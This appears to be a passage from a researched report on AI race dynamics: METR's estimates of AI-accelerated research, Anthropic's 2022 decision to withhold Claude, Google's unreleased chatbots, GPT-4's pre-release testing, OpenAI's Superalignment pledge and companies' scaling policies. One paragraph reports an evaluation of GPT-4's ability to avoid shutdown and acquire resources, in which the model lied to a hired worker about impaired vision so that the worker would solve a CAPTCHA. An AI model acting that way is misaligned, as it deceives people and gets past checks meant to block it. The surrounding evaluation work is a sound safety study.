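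METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

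The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and critics have offered less dramatic explanations for Anthropic's speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may just have been late to the same technique. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. On that reading, Anthropic did speed up, but a good part of its gain came from a one-time jump.

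OpenAI's acceleration looks even sharper. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last.

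OpenAI's general capability scores also show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, suggested on 5 December, that the reason is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while reasoning. In any case, the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to how fast OpenAI's lead over anyone is changing, because loss omits much of what makes a model useful.

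### Shorter leads or longer ones

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival. If both double their speed, the capability gap stays the same, but the rival can now close it in three months. A pause also uses up more of the lead. At the old speed, a two-month pause would have left the leader four months ahead. At the new speed, the rival makes what used to be four months of progress during the pause, which leaves the leader one month ahead.

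If only the leader doubles its speed, because its own AI does much of the research, the lead grows instead. In six months the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate and the rival makes half a year's worth, so a six-month lead becomes a full year. Such a leader could pause for a long time and still be ahead, but it would also have good reason to think that racing for another few months would allow a longer pause.

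Which of these happens depends largely on whether rivals can get the same help. If a company sells its best model, competitors can use it in their own research. A company that keeps the model for itself could pull away, unless its rivals soon build something comparable. Nostalgebraist's history supports the first possibility, because a doubling that began at OpenAI reached Anthropic about a year later, and Anthropic then took the lead.

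The open-weight figures don't fit either extreme well. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December was also about three. The indexes differ and all of them leave out private models, so a small change in the lag could easily go unnoticed. But if progress in closed models sped up over that year, open-weight models must have sped up too to stay three or four months behind. In that case, the gap in capability grew even though the lag in months stayed about the same.

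## What did Anthropic gain or lose by withholding Claude in 2022?

In 2022 Anthropic finished a chatbot but decided not to release it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later. Amodei says the decision gave the world some time and probably lost his company the lead in the consumer market. Anthropic mainly gave up the chance to be first on the market rather than a lead in capability, because OpenAI had a stronger model in private. News of the unreleased chatbot may also have helped start the race that Amodei wanted to avoid.

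### From training to release

Accounts differ on when Claude was ready. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, says training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Both could be right if the basic model was ready in spring and Anthropic spent the next few months turning it into a chatbot.

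OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed, and it launched Claude that month. Some people probably had access earlier. A commenter on *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled a limited release about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder. That would put the limited release in January 2023, but the date relies on one person's memory.

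Anthropic could have released Claude between three and eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, depending on when Claude was ready. After that date, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting.

Amodei gave his reasons again on a February 2026 podcast that NDTV covered. He had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He felt free to release Claude once somebody else had started the race, but said that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision to withhold it "very commercially expensive".

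Amodei had sounded less certain in 2024. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut." A race had begun anyway, and ChatGPT's release had drawn regulators' attention to dangers he had worried about for years. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, both the race and the political attention might have come sooner.

### Was Anthropic ahead?

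Anthropic was probably ahead of every chatbot the public could use, but it is much more doubtful that it was ahead of OpenAI's private models. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times, describes GPT-4 as nearly ready by mid-November 2022, after months of testing and fine-tuning. OpenAI must therefore have had a working GPT-4 by about the end of the summer. GPT-4 was stronger even than Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Any capability lead Anthropic had in the spring of 2022 may have disappeared by the time Amodei decided to withhold Claude.

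He seems to have known that Anthropic wasn't alone, since he said in the 2026 interview that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models." Anthropic's 2023 comparison was with the public state of the art, which left out any models OpenAI and Google had not released.

Anthropic describes delaying Claude's release, not pausing training, so any setback to its research probably came mainly through lost investment. By February 2023, OpenAI had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, while Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner and might have invested without ChatGPT, so the delay explains at most part of that difference.

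### Did news of Claude hurry OpenAI?

OpenAI may have released ChatGPT when it did because it had heard about Claude. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Anthropic v. OpenAI*, 2026) that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. A fuller version of the story in Inside Retail dates the rumours to mid-November. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but then, as one of the four put it, "we got to ship this in two weeks".

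The New York Times had reported much of this three years earlier, when memories were fresh. Its sources also described a sudden order in mid-November to release a chatbot in two weeks, and said some executives feared that rivals would upstage them before GPT-4 came out. But the sources didn't name Anthropic, and they said OpenAI also wanted feedback from users to improve the new model.

Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. It reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products, then returned to it in November after those products failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off an AI boom. Accounts also differ on who decided. One on techyes (2024) credits John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on the chatbot, with the final call on the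 launch date.

These explanations are compatible, since a company with a nearly finished chatbot, disappointing alternatives and a rumour about a competitor has several reasons to launch. The evidence that OpenAI hurried because of competition is fairly good, because two news organisations reported it years apart and agree on the timing. The claim that Anthropic was the competitor is plausible and probably partly true, but it isn't established. It rests mainly on Reuters' four sources, who spoke when the two companies were bitter rivals and both were preparing to go public.

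If it is true, Claude affected the race in two opposite ways. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude immediately delayed the first popular chatbot by at least three months, assuming Claude would have been as big a hit as ChatGPT. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, ChatGPT would have come out three or four months later, in March 2023 instead of November 2022. Amodei's "few months" refers only to the delay from withholding Claude.

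When people first suggested in 2023 that OpenAI may have released ChatGPT because it had heard about Claude, one reply was that OpenAI alone was responsible for the release. That is a fair point about blame, but a company planning to slow down still faces the problem that a rival can react to a model it has only heard about.

Secrecy made this worse. Amodei compares his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. In such a situation, if one side sees the other hold back, it may be more willing to do the same, as Fudenberg and Koh's models also suggest. Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision until March 2023. The reports describe OpenAI hearing about a chatbot, but nothing in them suggests it knew Anthropic had decided to hold the chatbot back. Without knowing that, OpenAI would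 have had trouble telling whether Anthropic was withholding a finished product or about to launch it.

### What Anthropic did with the time

Anthropic used the unreleased Claude for safety research and internal testing. In its 2023 essay, it argued that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge and correct its own answers using a written set of principles. The company was also working on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A powerful model was useful for all of this, but Anthropic could have kept studying Claude after releasing it. The delay's benefit was therefore only the extra work that its staff of about 50 could do without customers to serve, plus any problems they fixed before release.

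Amodei later argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be worth much. The first Claude was weaker still, so by his argument a few more months with it can't have done much for the problem he worries about most, though they may have helped with more ordinary faults.

OpenAI had less time to prepare ChatGPT. According to techyes, OpenAI's team had built much of the system but had not tested it for security weaknesses when the two-week sprint began, so they spent much of the sprint looking for safety problems. Anthropic's caution did not lead to better testing of ChatGPT, and if Claude did cause the rush, it led to less.

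### Money and reputation

Perrigo estimates that withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei says only that he thinks Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its launch, and Inside Retail reports that Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI. It caught up in late 2025 with a coding tool, after a long focus on business customers.

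Claude might well have been less successful than ChatGPT. Meta had released two AI systems that year; BlenderBot flopped, and the company withdrew Galactica after three days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored" of the chatbot that became ChatGPT. ChatGPT also probably cost millions of dollars a week to run, and it often broke down under the demand even though OpenAI had about 375 employees and Microsoft's support. A 50-person startup might have struggled to serve a tenth as many users.

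This uncertainty affects how much we can infer from the decision about Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring "fame and fortune", so he knowingly gave something up. But he couldn't have known he was giving up the fastest-growing consumer application in history. A company willing to forgo a moderate commercial opportunity in 2022 might not forgo tens of billions in revenue.

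Anthropic gained a better reputation among people concerned about AI safety, many of whom took the decision as evidence that it put safety before money and acclaim. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on costly signals, which are statements or actions that people can believe because the sender would be worse off for going back on them. CSET cited the delay of Claude as an example and argued that it showed a willingness to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT had set off. But in February 2026, after Anthropic had loosened its safety rules, Futurism described Amodei's telling of the story as "mythologizing".

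### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years thought withholding Claude was part of a general policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and got the impression that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell only the second-best and wait for somebody else to release a better one. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had understood the same thing.

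The first two generations of Claude fitted this policy, but Claude 3, released in March 2024, fitted it less easily. Anthropic advertised the largest version as outperforming its peers on most common benchmarks, and by some measures it was the best publicly available AI system. Critics argued that if the advertising was accurate, Anthropic had done what it had led people to believe it wouldn't do, and if the advertising was exaggerated, the company was intensifying the race with false claims.

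Defenders replied that Claude 3 barely advanced the frontier. They said that, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it did little better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and worse than a newer version. OpenAI also presumably had a stronger model on the way.

Anthropic's employees mostly disputed that there had been a promise. One wrote that, before joining, he had understood the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He had never understood it to rule out advancing the state of the art. Others said holding back might have been a priority for a time but was never an explicit commitment. By 2024 the company had its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its progress to its safeguards rather than to competitors' releases.

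Amodei's public remarks support parts of both accounts. On one podcast he said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations were building. In a 2023 interview he said Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it hadn't caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but that afterwards "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". A listener, especially an investor who had asked about it, could easily have taken the first remark as a sign that Anthropic intended to stay behind, though neither remark is a promise to do so.

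Even some critics accept that they know of no public statement in which Anthropic made the commitment. On the available evidence, Amodei probably described something like a policy of following in 2022, and at least two people heard it as firmer than the company now says it was. Outsiders can't tell whether he expressed himself badly, changed his mind or deliberately left a reassuring impression. The critics' better complaint is that, if ChatGPT had changed Anthropic's strategy, the company could have plainly told the people who may have invested or gone to work there because they believed it would hold back.

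Anthropic had reasonable grounds for such a change. Withholding Claude 3 would not have prevented a race that was already under way, and the company believes it needs powerful models to find out how dangerous they are. Amodei also argues that a commercially successful Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish policies similar to Anthropic's. In *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3*, a supporter of a pause replied that Anthropic could keep competing while calling on governments to stop the race, or seek an agreement with other laboratories to slow down.

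In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics thought this incompatible with any promise to hold back. Gwern disagreed, because a company can own the best model and sell only the second-best. Others doubted that investors would put up billions on those terms. But if Gwern is right, a company could have kept the promise and still built up a large private lead, which the promise would not have required it to spend on safety.

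## How did Google and OpenAI use their leads between 2021 and 2024?

Google and OpenAI each led in language models at some point between 2021 and 2024. Google kept its chatbots from the public for more than two years, then dropped much of its caution within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI spent about seven months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. For most of the next year no competitor had anything as good, but OpenAI seems to have used little of that lead to improve safety.

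### Google's unreleased chatbots

By 2020 two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had a chatbot more powerful than anything the public could use. De Freitas had started it, under the name Meena, as a side project. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, describes the researchers' attempts to release it. De Freitas's team proposed a limited release, but Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020.

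Shazeer then joined, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. Google tested it inside Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, but again did not offer a public demonstration. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations with LaMDA on stage. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found a chatbot company, although Pichai had asked them to stay.

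Google held back other models too. In the spring of 2022 it published papers on PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, and Imagen, which made pictures from written descriptions, but it released neither to the public. It also considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company decided against it when his claims that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy internally. Google later fired Lemoine after he made those claims publicly and published conversations with the model. That August, Gizmodo reported, Google opened LaMDA to some users through an app that allowed only a few kinds of conversation.

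### Why Google held back

Safety was part of the reason Google held back. Nemade's team wanted to release Meena, so he had no obvious motive to make the refusal sound principled. Pichai gave a similar explanation in an April 2026 podcast covered by PPC Land, calling the internal version of LaMDA "a lot more toxic at a level". The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) adds that LaMDA had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers human raters prefer. Pichai has an interest in presenting a missed opportunity as prudence, but other accounts also describe a chatbot that wasn't ready.

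These dangers were mostly offensive, biased or false answers, which also embarrass the company that produces them, so it is hard to separate Google's concern for safety from its concern for its reputation. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told staff that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Nemade said that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation".

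Google may also have held LaMDA back to protect its search business, but the evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for worries about safety and reputation. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement, and Fortune later wrote that such answers threatened to "cannibalize" search. The employees who spoke to the Journal described a narrower fear, that a bad public demonstration would hurt the advertising business. None of them is reported as saying that Google held LaMDA back because it would have competed with search.

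### What changed after ChatGPT

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former employees for *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which Insurance Journal carried. The employees said the leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers that compromises might be necessary. She said products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness.

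In February an employee wrote in an internal message that Bard, the chatbot Google was preparing, was "worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message. In March members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that she had added to its list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

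Google thus lowered its standards when waiting put it at a greater disadvantage. It could reasonably argue that the risk of releasing a chatbot had also changed, because millions of people had learned from ChatGPT that chatbots make mistakes. Some employees also thought Bard was safer than its competitors. But if safety had been the main obstacle to release, Google would probably have given more weight to a negative safety evaluation in March 2023.

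Google probably had a lead in chatbots in 2020 and 2021, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022, so for the last few months before ChatGPT's release Google was holding back a model weaker than GPT-4. Google had no access to GPT-4 and may not have known it was behind. Pichai recalled that OpenAI's progress was more visible to engineers who used its models for code than to people who used them for conversation.

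Google mainly gave up the chance to be first to market. It also lost some of its research lead, though apparently not on purpose. One former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers could struggle to get access to its most advanced models. De Freitas and Shazeer left and took their knowledge with them. Google had also published the Transformer, which Shazeer had helped to invent and which is the type of model behind ChatGPT.

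The delay improved safety modestly. Google says it made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years. In 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, but this came after it lost the group's two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute over research. By 2023 employees described the group as demoralised, and two said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary.

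### The seven months before GPT-4's release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, a little over seven months later. In between, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to cybersecurity, to look for dangerous behaviour. It then trained the model to refuse harmful requests and built systems to detect misuse. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

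The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It found the model ineffective at this. In one test, though, GPT-4 told a worker hired online that it had impaired vision, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA for it. The testers couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release.

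It is hard to say how much of the seven months OpenAI gave up for safety. The training that taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests also made it better at following ordinary ones, and OpenAI would have needed some of it to have a product worth selling. The New York Times reported that GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November, so up to four of the months may have been optional, depending on what "nearly" meant.

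The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives one reason for OpenAI's six months of safety work that was unrelated to faults in the model. The company worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would speed up the race and lower safety standards. It asked expert forecasters how to reduce that risk. They predicted that a quieter launch and another six-month wait would both help, but OpenAI did not wait the additional six months.

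OpenAI delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid a race, but on 30 November 2022, just past the middle of the delay, it launched ChatGPT. Although ChatGPT ran on a weaker model, it set off the code red at Google and much of the race that followed. The forecasters' advice to launch quietly might not have helped either, since OpenAI noted that quiet launches have limited effect when a new ability is easy for the public to use.

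If a leader shares its model with a partner, delaying the release requires the partner to wait too. Some people used versions of GPT-4 through Microsoft before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed one in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think that model posed a huge risk, but wanted reliable habits in place before more powerful models arrived. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to testers in February 2023, also ran on GPT-4, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations after users reported disturbing replies.

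### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

GPT-4's public lead lasted eleven to twelve months. Google released Gemini Ultra on 8 February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March. Neither was far ahead of the original GPT-4. Gemini scored higher or lower than GPT-4 on a broad multiple-choice test, depending on how the questions were asked. By then OpenAI had an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook it in late March in a public ranking based on people's preferences between anonymous answers. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta's Llama 3.1 brought open-weight models to roughly the same level.

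OpenAI's private lead over Google, measured by how long Google took to reach GPT-4's level, was somewhere between nine and sixteen months. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022. Google said in May 2023 that it was still training Gemini, and it published Gemini Ultra's scores that December. These dates don't show how far ahead OpenAI was by then, because OpenAI had kept improving its own models.

A lead of nine months or more would have been long enough for the kind of slowdown Aschenbrenner later proposed, with several months to spare. But the lead came when models contributed little to AI research, much earlier than he wanted the slowdown to happen.

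### Was OpenAI holding back GPT-5?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said at an MIT event on 13 April that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and responded, "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI was therefore already doing roughly what the letter asked on this point.

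Altman didn't present this as a pause, and he said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, which he thought raised safety issues the letter had left out. He also had a technical reason not to start a much larger training run. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes him as saying that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways".

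The long wait for GPT-5 is weak evidence of restraint. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and late that year several reports described a new model as behind schedule and more expensive than expected, as Fortune (2025) recounts. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, so it seems to have kept working at full speed on other ways of improving its models.

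### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made its clearest promise to spend part of its lead on safety in July 2023, four months after releasing GPT-4. It announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

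The team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in The New Yorker (quoted in *OpenAI #16*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi) that the team received 1–2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who worked on or closely with it. A researcher told them most of that was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

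The wording gave OpenAI some flexibility. The 20% applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. If the last was the plan, the team was receiving its share on schedule, but OpenAI disbanded it after ten months. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

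OpenAI could have kept its pledge without a long delay. If progress were proportional to computing power, giving the team 20% of it for those ten months would have delayed OpenAI's other work by two months. A 5% share would have delayed it by about two weeks, and the share the team reportedly received by three to six days. These figures cover only one team, and OpenAI had other people working on safety, but it had created this team to address a danger it said could cause human extinction.

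Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. In posts covered by Goldman (2024), he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also urged the colleagues who stayed to change the company's culture. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which left the team without Sutskever's influence, but one said the shortage had existed from the start.

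Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model and that they favoured close testing of models in development over theories about future ones. OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 members into other research groups. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in having safety researchers work alongside others, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The law professor Salib (2024), more critical in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, rejected the idea that the team might have become unnecessary, because its leaders could easily have moved to other prestigious work at the company. He also thought that OpenAI still had the best AI systems at the time and so hadn't been forced into the change by falling behind.

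### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. Three people described pressure on the safety team, and one said managers had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

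An anonymous member of the testing team said a week had been enough but that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand, and leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and video features for more safety work. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

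OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published in August, sets out the rule behind the tests, which allows the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards is rated medium or lower. Such a rule gives little protection if the company fixes the launch date first. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4 and may have needed less testing, but one week is far shorter than several months, and the team member said, "Let's not do it again."

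### Is gradual release a safety measure?

OpenAI has a serious reason for not holding models back. A developer that releases gradually stronger models can find faults that laboratory tests miss, while the models are still too weak to do great harm. The public and governments also get time to adjust. In The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman had no regrets about ChatGPT and called its release a public service, because OpenAI would otherwise have kept building in private.

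ChatGPT's release in the middle of GPT-4's delay helped to make GPT-4 safer. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and on its internal tests GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one common type of invention. OpenAI also used records of how people had misused earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick.

Critics answer that early release makes the public into test subjects. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues that products should stay in the laboratory until developers have fully tested them and made them safe. It quotes a Microsoft vice president, who said in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Microsoft's new Bing chatbot illustrates both positions, because users quickly found faults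 that the company had missed, but did so by having disturbing conversations.

The critics' standard is hard to meet, since nobody can test a chatbot for everything that millions of people will try. But OpenAI's argument only works for mistakes that people can notice and correct. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a weapon, or one that behaves well until it has more power. It also leaves out how a release affects competitors. OpenAI learned a great deal about chatbots from releasing ChatGPT, but the release also led Google to lower its standards for launching one.

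A leader could release models gradually and still slow down, by spending longer on each step. OpenAI came closest to doing so with GPT-4.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had a lead after August 2022 but may not have been sure of it. Its hurry to launch ChatGPT suggests that it feared being overtaken even though it already had GPT-4. By April 2023, with GPT-4 on sale and no close rival, Altman could say publicly that GPT-5 would have to wait.

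The seven-month delay cost OpenAI sales, though the company needed some of that time to finish the product anyway. It lost little capability, because its researchers had GPT-4 throughout. The delay gave OpenAI a safer product and some early evidence on whether a model could escape human control. The Superalignment team achieved less. In December 2023 it published a study on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

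The testing times appear to fit the race models' prediction. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 when it was far ahead, and a week on the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o when Google and Anthropic had caught up. But GPT-4 was also a bigger advance with less predictable risks, which could explain much of the difference. The Superalignment pledge fits less well. OpenAI could most easily have kept it in the second half of 2023, but by most accounts the team was already short of computing power before Google or Anthropic released a model to match GPT-4.

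## What have companies promised to do if they are ahead?

In its Superalignment pledge, OpenAI promised computing power regardless of its position in the race. Several companies have also promised in writing to stop or delay work under certain conditions, usually when a model becomes dangerous, whoever is ahead. In its current policy, Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a lead, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had reached the danger threshold on which this promise depends, but the promise probably still didn't require it to delay anything.

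### Promises about danger and about rivals

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its 2018 Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

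This promise applies only if OpenAI is behind. It could still help another company use a lead for safety, because a leader can slow down more easily once its nearest rival has joined it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough, and it did not promise to slow down if it was ahead.

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exceptions to this promise grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause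 a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached a "critical" level of danger until it had worked out adequate safeguards. AI that speeds up AI research would reach that level if, for example, it made progress five times faster for several months. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more careful than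 the rival.

Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce. A risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. This condition restrains a leader more than a follower, since a model is less likely to uniquely enable an attack once another company has released a similar one. Google DeepMind promised in 2024 to pause work, or take other protective steps, if a model reached its warning thresholds too early. In 2025 it added that its use of these rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

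By 2025, then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all left themselves a way out if their rivals were careless.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic had described its old policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language on 24 February 2026, when version 3 replaced the whole policy. The main changes, as Williams and Freund describe them, were these:

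| Subject | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic must do this at a later capability level | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| First threshold for AI that does AI research | A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | AI progress doubles in speed |
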